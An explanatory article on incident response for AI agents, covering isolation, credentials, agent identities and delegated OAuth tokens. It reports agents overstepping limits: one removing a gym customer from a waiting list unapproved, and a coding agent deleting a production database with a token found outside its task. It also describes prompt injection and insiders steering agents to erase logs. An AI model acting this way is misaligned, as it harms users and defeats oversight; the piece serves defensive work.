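# Incident response for compromised AI agents: isolating the agent and separating its actions from people's

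## What an agent incident is and how responders work through it

Incident response is the part of computer security that deals with harm once it has begun. Responders stop the damage, find everything it affected, establish the cause and restore normal service. Their methods were developed for intruders, malicious software and careless or dishonest employees, and AI agents add another kind of actor. An AI agent is a language model, connected to tools, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with limited human direction. An agent incident is any harm or unauthorised action that comes about through an AI agent. In addition to their usual work, responders often have to determine whether a person or the agent took a given action, because the logs may not show which.

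The problem is spreading as more organisations adopt agents. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of organisations expected to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027, while only 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

### Agents, credentials and logs

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. A tool might search the web, query a database, send an email or run a program. The model returns text that names a tool and specifies how to use it. The harness runs that tool call and includes the result in the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The harness also stores the agent's memory, meaning notes and earlier results that it feeds back to the model in later steps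 or sessions.

The harness needs credentials for most of this. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, a certificate, an access token or an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests).

Access control works much like a hotel's key cards. At the front desk, the clerk checks a guest's passport to confirm that she is the person on the booking, which is authentication. The booking determines which doors she may open, which is authorisation. She may open her own room and the pool, but nobody else's room. The clerk then gives her a key card, the equivalent of an access token, which opens those doors until noon on Friday without another passport check. Each lock records the number of every card that opens it and the time, and these records form an audit log. If she loses the card on Wednesday, the desk can cancel it early, which is revocation.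 The locks can't detect who is holding the card, so if she lends it to a friend, the log shows her card for both of them, and cancelling it locks both of them out.

### Three causes of an agent incident

Sometimes an outsider steals an agent's credentials, the secret keys or tokens it uses to prove its identity to services and other agents. Attackers can steal these when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The thief then acts under the agent's name without going through the model, so limits on the model's behaviour don't apply, and the agent may be idle the whole time.

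In other cases the attacker works through the agent's input rather than its credentials, most often by prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably identify which words have authority.

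An attacker can misuse an agent's existing access without needing a password. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they all come from a trusted identity. An attacker can also make the request openly. In another of the directorate's examples, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because it has the necessary permissions.

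The remaining cause is an agent departing from its task without being told to, with no attacker involved. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted in a warning the next day that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The directorate classes this as specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but in a way that conflicts with the intention behind it.

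Injection differs from departure in that someone directed the agent's action. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses "uninstructed" only for actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. An injected command therefore counts as an instruction, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. A recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, similarly separates attacks on AI systems from harm caused by an AI system's misuse or malfunction, and proposes separate guidance for each.

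During an incident, a responder may not know which of the three causes is at work, because all three can leave the same log entry showing that an account changed a record at a given time. The cause matters most for the repair. Responders need to replace a stolen key, remove an injected instruction from wherever the agent read it, or give an agent that strayed by itself narrower permissions or a more clearly defined task. How often each cause occurs is hard to say. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a forecast by Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal breaches of company policy rather than attacks. But that figure is a prediction, and it covers both employees who share too much information and agents that misbehave.

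### The response process, step by step

Many organisations base their response plans on the NIST guide SP 800-61. Its 2012 edition described incident response as a cycle of four phases, which a separate team could usually complete in a day or two. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), replaced that cycle with six continuous functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It did so because incidents had become frequent and recovery now often takes weeks or months. The revision also maps the old phases onto the new functions, and the older names are still the easiest way to follow the work: preparation, detection, analysis, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned.

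The guide's definition of an incident, taken from a 2014 US statute, is broad enough to cover agents. It includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies as well as threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An agent breaking a rule while using access it legitimately holds can therefore count as an incident, even if no attacker is involved.

Practitioners mostly think the incident response process still works for agents, with some reservations. Two industry speakers take much the same position in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of a workshop held that May. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, rejected the idea that existing plans already cover AI, and also the idea that AI needs an entirely new model. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described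 the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. However, every step of the process changes in some way.

To prepare for incidents, an organisation writes a policy, decides who may shut a system down, keeps inventories and makes sure that logs exist. For agents, the inventory has to list each agent with its tools and permissions, and ordinary system logs are not enough. Meghnagi and colleagues call for logging at least the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls, the searches that fetch documents for the model, and the identity behind each interaction. This material forms a run record when it is stored in sequence with tool results and any human approvals. Because prompts routinely contain personal and confidential data, the same group advises strict access controls and limited retention periods. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents should run where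 they have no write access to logs, because an agent that can edit the log can corrupt the evidence.

Detection normally looks for malware, odd logins and strange network traffic. An agent incident may involve none of these, and the agent may have had permission for every action it took. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that when an attacker prompts a customer-service chatbot to reveal another customer's data, the exchange looks like any other successful request on the network. Monitoring then has to cover patterns of behaviour, such as an unusual sequence of tool calls, a jump in the number of documents the agent retrieves, or a burst of refusals followed by a request that succeeds. That last pattern often means someone kept rephrasing a request until the model complied.

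Nelson and colleagues say that analysis should establish the sequence of events, the assets involved in each, and the root cause, and that responders should preserve the integrity of the data they collect. With an agent, the evidence includes prompts, retrieved documents and the contents of memory, any of which may contain the instruction that started the incident. Some of this evidence may never have been stored. In NIST's programme, James Perry, head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as ephemeral and often unlogged.

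Investigators cannot simply run the agent again to see what it does, because the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. They must reconstruct the episode from records. Meghnagi and colleagues say investigators should also ask what the agent could have reached from the compromised session, as well as what it did. This includes which documents it could retrieve, which tools it could call, and which other systems trusted its output. They also mention that a commercial AI model may refuse to examine the hostile prompts because of its safety training.

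Containment means keeping the incident from growing. Nelson and colleagues' typical measures are to quarantine malware, move an infected machine to an isolated network or halt an infected container (a packaged program running in its own compartment). These measures all depend on the danger being in a particular machine. But an agent's reach comes from its credentials, which may give it access to a dozen services run by other companies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop doubted whether isolating a single host would be enough. Lambros said containment must now apply to what the agent is authorized to do instead of to sections of the network.

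Isolating an agent means removing its ability to act on other systems, whether or not its process is still running. Isolation can be partial. Meghnagi and colleagues want responders to be able to withdraw an agent's access to one connected service within minutes, without taking down the whole application. Saul warns that stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave other systems waiting for work that will never arrive.

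Eradication removes whatever would let the incident start again. Ordinarily, that means deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the flaws that let the attacker in. After an agent incident there may be no malware to delete, but a planted instruction can survive in the agent's memory or in a document that it will read again. Permissions can also outlast their purpose. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components, and so reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* warns that access can also linger through agents that an organisation has stopped using but never properly shut down.

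For recovery, Nelson and colleagues list clean backups, rebuilt systems, patches and changed passwords. Developers can likewise return an agent to an earlier version whose behaviour they know. Repairs to an agent are less contained than a software patch, however, because a reworded system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model), a new filter or a newer model can each change behaviour that seems unrelated to the fault. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore want a standing set of hostile and ordinary tests rerun after every fix. Restoring the agent also does not undo what it did outside the organisation, for example in the system that held the gym customer's place on the waiting list.

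Teams used to save lessons learned for a meeting at the end of the response. Nelson and colleagues now want teams to share lessons as soon as they find them, and to finish with a report on the incident and the response. After an agent incident, the hard part is often identifying the lesson. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that when one agent plans a payment, another looks up the details and a third carries it out, fragmented logs can make it difficult to determine which component or design choice caused the error.

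### Four identity arrangements

Much of this work depends on which identity the agent uses, a choice made long before the incident. There are four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a log records | What a responder can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| **Own identity:** an account or certificate that one agent uses and nothing else does | The agent, on every action, though not necessarily the person who set the task | That agent alone |
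| **Shared account:** one non-human account for several agents or programs | The account, but not which agent or program acted | The account, and with it everything that depends on it |
| **Borrowed identity:** a person's own login or token, which the agent uses | The person, whoever acted | The person's login or token, which may also stop the person's work |
| **Delegated token:** an access token that names both the person whose authority the agent uses and the agent | Both names, if the receiving service writes both down | The agent's token, while the person carries on working |

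Suppose forty messages disappear from a manager's mailbox one afternoon while she is answering mail and an agent is sorting it. If the agent has its own identity, a responder can disable that account and filter the log by its name to see what it did. If the agent is working under her login, disabling the login locks her out too. The log lists all forty deletions under her name, and someone has to decide which were hers. Log records that mix human and agent actions under the same identity form a hybrid trail. Investigators may wrongly blame her for something the agent did, or attribute to the agent a deletion that she made and does not want to admit.

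Responders can cut off an agent that acts alone and read its log directly, but when a log mixes the agent's actions with a person's, they must separate the two before they can say what the agent did. A shared account causes a similar problem even when no people are involved, because responders still have to tell one program from another. Even an unmixed log shows only which identity acted. That isn't enough for attribution, which means establishing which agent, person or organisation caused an action. The agent's name appears in the log both when a thief uses its key and when the agent follows an injected instruction.

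Specialists differ over what responders should rely on. Some want every agent to have a separate identity, so that responders always have one thing to switch off and one name to search for. Others want the agent to act under a person's delegated authority, so that each action can be traced to someone accountable for it. A third group would rely mainly on the record of the agent's run, because only that record shows what the agent read and did before it acted. The three groups disagree about how quickly responders can isolate an agent, whether responders can later tell a person's actions from an agent's, whether they should stop the agent before or after preserving its state, and how anyone can trace an agent that arrives from another organisation.

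## The case for giving every agent its own identity

Supporters of separate identities want to be able to tell agents apart before anything goes wrong. They would give each agent its own identity and list it in an inventory with its permissions and a named person responsible for it. The agent's credentials would expire quickly to limit the use of a stolen one. The aim is to let responders see what an agent did with one log filter and stop it with one switch.

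Microsoft uses the example of a company that runs the same sales assistant for several teams, including ones for North America, South America and startups. Suppose the South American assistant starts emailing customers each other's quotes. If the assistants share one account, the responder has to shut them all down or let the leak continue while she works out which one is responsible. If each has its own identity, she can stop only the South American assistant. She can also look up its owner and ask what it was supposed to be doing.

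### What governments recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance back this approach in guidance released on 1 May 2026. They want developers to build each agent as "a distinct principal", meaning an identity with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents and the roles each may fill, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. It should also regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. That comparison may be the most useful part for a responder, because it can reveal agents whose activity they wouldn't otherwise know to look for in the logs.

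The directorate would replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential only when it needs one, and it should prove its identity again before every privileged request. Agents and services should check each other's certificates whenever they connect, so an impostor cannot pose as either side.

Accountability is harder to arrange. The directorate warns that agents may start secondary tasks or create sub-agents without their operators noticing, so it would bar agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing on authority without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Organisations should set out in policy who is legally accountable for their agents and who owns the risk. However, the registry in the guidance ties an agent to roles, while the idea of naming a person for each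 agent comes more from products such as Microsoft's. The guidance also uses invented scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much these steps would shorten a real incident.

NIST treats much of this as unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems with commercial products. They ask what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether it should stay fixed or change with the task. They also ask how an organisation should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, and how it can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what the agent will do. Two other questions they raise, how to make an agent's logs tamper-proof and how to tie its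 actions back to a person's authorisation, bear directly on investigations. The project would begin with agents inside an enterprise and exclude those from untrusted outsiders.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. ("SI" is the government's new term for AI.) The practice guide that Booth and colleagues describe as the eventual product will not be ready for some time.

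### How a program receives an identity

A system can first identify an agent and then issue it a credential that soon expires. This is better than giving each agent its own password, which would create more passwords to steal. Engineers call a running program or service, such as an agent, a workload. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

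To set this up, an administrator first registers the workload under a name, such as "sales assistant, South America". The administrator also records how to recognise it, for example by the packaged program it runs from and the system account it runs under.

The agent starts without any secret. It requests an identity from a small helper program on the same machine. The helper has already proved to a central server which machine it is on. It uses the operating system to identify the process that made the request, then compares the result with the registration. This check, called attestation, doesn't rely on the agent's description of itself.

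If the details match, the server signs a certificate containing the registered name, and the helper passes the certificate and a private key to the agent. The agent uses the key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. If a service can't accept certificates, the agent can request a signed token instead.

The certificate is short-lived, and the helper fetches a replacement before it expires, so the agent keeps working and nobody has to copy a key by hand. Once the process ends, the renewals stop and the last certificate expires.

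Organisations can give each agent its own identity without waiting for a new standard. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a follow-up to the concept paper, lists SPIFFE among the existing foundations. Newer work builds on SPIFFE, including a proposed standard for workloads operating across several systems.

Attestation can establish that the approved program is running, but it won't reveal that an agent has read an injected instruction, because the agent is still running that program. The identity also belongs to the process rather than to each agent within it. Unless the organisation separates them, two agents in one process will share an identity, as will two copies of a program that match the same registration.

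### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra Agent ID extends Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins, with a type of identity made for AI agents. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) gives 1 May 2026 as the date it became generally available. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving agents built with Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, onto the new identities, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

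In Entra, an administrator or developer creates a template called a blueprint, for example "Sales Assistant Agent", and each team's assistant gets its own identity made from it. The blueprint holds the credentials for these identities, which have none of their own. When the South American team's assistant needs to read a calendar, the service hosting it signs in as the blueprint and requests an exchange token for that assistant. The hosting service then trades the exchange token for an access token that the calendar service will accept. The access token carries the assistant's identity, and when the token expires, the hosting service repeats the exchange.

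How well this resists theft depends on which credential the blueprint uses. Microsoft allows either a managed identity, where its cloud platform authenticates the software and nobody handles a secret, or a client secret, a string that works for anyone who has it. An organisation that uses a client secret can therefore have short-lived access tokens that all depend on one long-lived secret.

Microsoft's agent identities give responders much of what supporters of separate identities promise. Responders can filter sign-in logs to show only agents, or only one kind of agent identity. They can disable a single agent, every agent made from a blueprint, or all agent identities in the organisation. Each agent should also have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for its purpose and for decisions about its future, whom responders can contact during an incident. According to Entra Diff, sponsors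 can disable an agent but can't turn it back on, so a sponsor who notices a problem can act without also being able to end the shutdown too early.

Independent tests found weaknesses in this separation. Compass Security, a security-testing firm, reported in *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) that a stolen blueprint credential may affect every agent identity under that blueprint. It also found that a blueprint can always create new agent identities, even when the administration pages don't show that it has permission to. If a thief has the blueprint's credential, disabling the South American assistant isn't enough, because the thief could act through another assistant or create a new one. The responder has to disable the blueprint and replace its credentials, which stops every team's assistant, the disruption that separate identities were meant to prevent.

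Listing an agent's own permissions may not show everything it could have reached. Agents can also inherit permissions through their blueprint, and Compass Security found that these don't appear in the list. A separate identity doesn't keep an agent's access narrow either. When the firm tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944, including six that the firm rated as dangerous.

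A single log filter cannot always separate an agent's actions from people's. Some systems accept only user accounts, so Microsoft lets an organisation give an agent a second account that works like an employee's. Requests from that account can appear in logs as a user's requests, so Microsoft tells investigators to match them against the sign-in logs to find out whether a person or an agent made them. To do this, investigators have to know that the second account exists.

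### Why teams share accounts instead

Sharing credentials is usually quicker than giving each agent its own. NIST observes that giving an agent a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. If ten agents use the same key, a developer has to request, store and replace only one. Many developers also prefer to run agents on their own computers, where the agents can use the login already there. A commenter on NIST's post from Atsign, which makes identity software for agents, wrote that these habits all began as the fastest way to get an agent working.

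The services that agents connect to can also make it hard to give each agent its own identity. A service may offer only broad access through its API keys, with no way to give one agent less access than another. If a system accepts only user accounts, a team may resort to an employee's login unless its identity provider has a workaround like Microsoft's. The team may also have to pay for a licence. According to Entra Diff, Microsoft's access policies for agents now require a licence for Agent 365, its agent-management product.

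Strict rules can make sharing worse. Microsoft warns that if an administrator blocks all agent identities, teams may move their agents to ordinary application identities that are harder to see. The agents would keep running, but a filter for agents would no longer find them.

It is hard to say how common sharing is. NIST says that giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become a common pattern. Its post draws on the public comments and on discussions with people in the industry, and gives no percentages. People who answer a consultation on agent identity aren't a random sample of those who run agents, so this is informed opinion rather than a measurement. NIST's claim also mostly concerns people lending agents their own logins, rather than several agents sharing one non-human account. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about keys shared among agents, but doesn't estimate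 how many organisations share them.

### Forgotten identities

If every agent has its own identity, an organisation has far more identities to manage, and some will remain after the agents they were made for are gone. An attacker who gains control of one of these leftover identities gets whatever access nobody remembered to remove. Microsoft expects customers to have "thousands, maybe millions" of agents and accepts that people can't supervise them by hand.

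Entra automates the upkeep. If a sponsor leaves the company, it transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. A policy now in preview notifies an agent's owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455, as Entra Diff reports. But an administrator has to turn the policy on, and it works only on idle identities, so an intruder who uses a forgotten identity every week would keep it active. The manager who inherits an agent may also know nothing about it, so even an inventory that names someone for every agent may not lead a responder to anyone who can help.

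Even so, shared accounts don't solve this problem. A forgotten agent on a shared account never looks idle because other programs keep using the account, and nobody can safely delete the account without first finding out what else depends on it. With separate identities, an administrator at least has a list to work through.

Expiring credentials also reduce the danger, although how much depends on the design. With SPIRE, a forgotten registration is of little use to an outsider who can't run a program that passes the attestation check. In Entra, the blueprint's credential can keep producing tokens for a forgotten agent as long as both remain enabled. An organisation cleaning up should probably start with old blueprints, since each may control many identities.

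### Agents that live for seconds

Some agents exist only long enough to finish one task, and some divide their work among sub-agents they create. No administrator could register each of these by hand, but software can issue their identities. In Entra, a program can create new identities from a blueprint, and in SPIRE one registration can cover any number of copies of an agent. NIST says that an agent's credentials should be as short-lived as the agent, and that existing standards already allow this.

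These two methods leave different evidence. If every sub-agent has its own identity, a responder can separate the one that read a poisoned web page from the hundred that didn't. But the log may be full of names that each appear for a few seconds, and the responder needs to know which agent created which. A blueprint shows only that they are the same kind of agent. Stopping the parent may not stop its sub-agents if their credentials are still valid. The Australian Signals Directorate's recorded chain of grants would show each sub-agent's parent, provided that the software records the chain when it creates the sub-agent.

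If all copies of an agent share one name, a responder can easily filter the log and stop all the copies together. But, as with a shared account, she can't use the name to tell one copy from another.

So the rule of one identity per agent depends on what an organisation counts as one agent. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an identity should last or change with the task. For most investigations, a reasonable compromise would be to give each deployed agent a lasting identity and each run its own number, which would appear in the logs for every sub-agent. That would keep the inventory manageable, but it only works if the services receiving the agent's requests record the run number.

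### Who asked for the action

The most serious objection is that an agent's name doesn't show who asked it to act. If the update agent in the directorate's example has its own identity, the record of the deleted firewall logs will correctly name the agent, but the name of the malicious insider who requested the deletion may appear nowhere. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little access gets a more privileged program to act for them.

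Naming an owner for an agent doesn't show who requested a particular action. The update agent's owner can explain what it is for and who is allowed to use it, but may never have heard of the request. The more people use an agent, the less investigators can learn about any one action from its owner's name. This matters less for an agent that runs every night on a schedule, because nobody makes a request each time. The agent's name and owner may then be enough to start with, unless an attacker has planted instructions in what it reads.

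Supporters of separate identities can reply that it is possible to name both the agent and the person. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them. Entra can issue a delegated token that, according to Microsoft, has the user as its subject and the agent identity as its actor.

However, an agent can be harder to block when it acts for a person. Entra's Conditional Access policies decide whether to allow a sign-in, but policies aimed at agent identities don't cover delegated requests because, according to Entra Diff, the token's subject in those requests is the user. An administrator who relies on such a policy to block a suspicious sales assistant could stop the work it does under its own name but miss what it does for signed-in staff. To be sure of stopping both, she should disable the assistant's identity itself, which Microsoft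 says blocks its access and prevents it from getting new tokens.

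## The case for letting an agent act under a person's authority

Another group of specialists would give the agent no access of its own and have it use the access of the person who assigns the task. If a manager asks it to sort her mail, it can open her mailbox because she can, but it can't open the payroll database because she doesn't have access to it.

An agent with its own account needs enough access to serve everyone who uses it, so it may be able to read files that some of those people can't. An agent working under one person's authority can never do more than that person can. The company also doesn't have to work out new permissions for each agent, because its existing rules on which files each employee can see still apply when the employee works through an agent. If an employee changes department, her agent's access changes with hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025),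 a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online sign-in standards, recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output.

A person also remains accountable for what the agent does. The employee who made a request can tell a responder what she asked for and why. And if the agent's actions are recorded under her name, she has a reason to check its work.

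### The confused deputy

This kind of problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler write the notes over the billing records.

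Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the customer hand over access to a file along with its name, which a customer without access couldn't do.

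Suppose a junior analyst wants to read a spreadsheet of the directors' salaries, which the file server would not let her open. Her company has a research agent whose own account can read every shared folder, because it answers questions for everyone up to the finance director. She asks the agent to summarise the spreadsheet. The server checks the agent's account, which has access, and sends the file. The agent then gives her the summary. The server logs only that the research agent read a spreadsheet.

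The company could instruct the model to refuse an analyst's requests for files she isn't allowed to read. The model would then have to know who may read what, and stick to the rule whatever story she told. If the agent uses her authority instead, the server refuses the request just as it would if she had tried to open the file herself, however persuasive she was with the model.

This protection is weaker against outsiders. Suppose the finance director asks the agent to go through his email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send the salary spreadsheet to an outside address. The agent is using the director's authority, so the server releases the file. The agent is a confused deputy again, now acting for an email sender who has little access. Working under a person's authority limits an attacker to what that person can reach, which is a great deal for a finance director.

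### How an agent borrows a person's identity

The easiest way to give an agent someone's authority is to let it use their login as a borrowed identity, which often requires no setup.

An agent that controls a web browser can use any site where its user has signed in. When she signs in, the site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request to identify her. The site therefore records each request under her name, whether she or the agent made it. South warns that because these agents use the pages meant for people, they bypass the controls that companies have built into their APIs, the interfaces that programs use.

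A personal access token is a string that a user creates in her account settings so that her scripts can act for her on a service, such as one that stores source code. She can paste the token into a file that the agent reads, and the service then logs the agent's requests under her username. Some services also record which token each request used. This helps distinguish the agent's requests from hers if she created a token for the agent alone, but helps much less if her scripts use the same token.

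Developers often manage cloud servers by typing commands. Once a developer signs in, the command-line tool saves her credentials on her computer under a named profile. An agent that runs commands in her terminal can use that profile automatically, even if she only meant the agent to edit code.

In each case, the service's log typically records a time, her username, a network address and the action. If the agent runs on her laptop, the address is also the one she normally uses. The entry doesn't show that a program chose the action, which program it was, what instruction it was following or whether she approved. South says services often log an agent's request the same way as the user's own, and calls the result "a black hole for accountability and forensics".

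The claim that a person stays answerable for an agent's actions is weaker when the log records both of their actions under the person's name. If forty messages are deleted from a manager's account, nobody can prove from such a log whether she or her agent deleted them.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He places the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, also dates it to 24 April.

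The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found credentials that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this, it looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool, and says he didn't know it could delete anything.

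The agent sent Railway a single request with the token, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. The backups stored with the volume were deleted too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

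When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as a confession, but it is better treated as a lead, because the model wrote it after the deletion and could have produced a plausible account whether or not it was accurate.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the main events. Railway's API handled the request as it would one from a person at the command line or an automated deployment script. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API carried them out at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that the recovery was apparently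 complete and that the outlet had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane says Railway gave them no way to restrict a token to certain operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but accepts that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's token had the broadest access Railway offers, covering everything in his account. He wanted a command-line token that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one.

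Limiting the agent to Crane's authority didn't help him, because he was entitled to delete his own database. He needed an agent that could do far less than he could, and a hosting company that could distinguish the agent's requests from his.

### Trading for a token with two names

A delegated token can meet both needs because it identifies the agent as well as the person and can be limited to a small part of the person's access.

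The usual way to get one relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without having her password. Many people have seen it at work on a screen asking whether an app may read their calendar. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, set out how a program can trade one token for another. The trade takes place at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens for a company's services. For the manager's mail agent, it could go as follows:

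1. The manager signs in and allows the agent to organise her mail. The agent's software receives a token that represents her, called the subject token.
2. The agent gets a token that represents itself, called the actor token. SPIRE could issue this after checking which program is running.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server and requests a new one. It can specify the mail service as the destination and ask only for permission to read and move messages.
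4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and decides whether this agent may act for this person. To help with that decision, the manager's token can include a "may_act" entry naming who is allowed to act for her.
5. If the request passes, the server issues a new token with both names and an expiry time. The examples in the standard last for a minute or an hour.
6. The agent presents the new token to the mail service, which decides whether to carry out the request.

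The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "company-mail",
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "scope": "mail.read mail.move",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-agent" }
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement the server makes about the token. The "sub" claim identifies the subject, the manager whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" claim identifies the actor, which is the agent. The other lines give the server that issued the token, the service it is for, its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and what it permits. The server normally signs the token, so changing a name would invalidate the signature.

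If the agent had sent only the manager's token, the new token would have had no "act" claim. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the mail service cannot distinguish the agent from the manager. An impersonation token may still be safer than a borrowed login, since it can expire sooner and permit less, but the log still doesn't show which of them acted. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and everyone can see that it represents someone else.

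A company can easily end up with impersonation by accident. The actor token is optional, and even when an agent sends one, the server's configuration determines whether the new token names both the manager and the agent. A supplier may therefore truthfully say that its product supports token exchange even though the company's logs will show only the manager's name, so the company should ask to see a token and check that it has both names.

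The exchange doesn't link the new token to the old one. If responders revoke the manager's original token, the agent's new token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has set up its systems to revoke that one too. This matters little if the new token lasts a minute, but more if the server has also issued a refresh token, which a program can use to get more access tokens while the user is away.

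A delegated token might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If the agent had worked with a token limited to staging, Railway could have refused to delete a production volume. But Crane's old token would still have been in the file where it was stored. Delegation only works if the agent can't get at the person's more powerful credentials, which is hard to guarantee when the agent runs on that person's computer with access to their files.

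Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service. The customer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may use, and Railway issues short-lived tokens that aren't stored on disk. He says agents can't go rogue because the service gives them a fixed set of tools, but an agent that finds an old token elsewhere on the computer can still call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

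### Chains of agents

An agent may pass part of a job to another program. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, uses the example of Alice, who authorises an agent to book a business trip. The request passes from her employer's systems to a booking company, and then to a tool inside that company. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, the last token in the chain can record the whole route by placing one "act" claim inside another:

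```
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-tool",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, the booking tool, is making the current request. The most deeply nested actor, the travel agent, was the first to act for Alice. An investigator can read from the inside out to see that Alice authorised the travel agent, which then called the booking tool.

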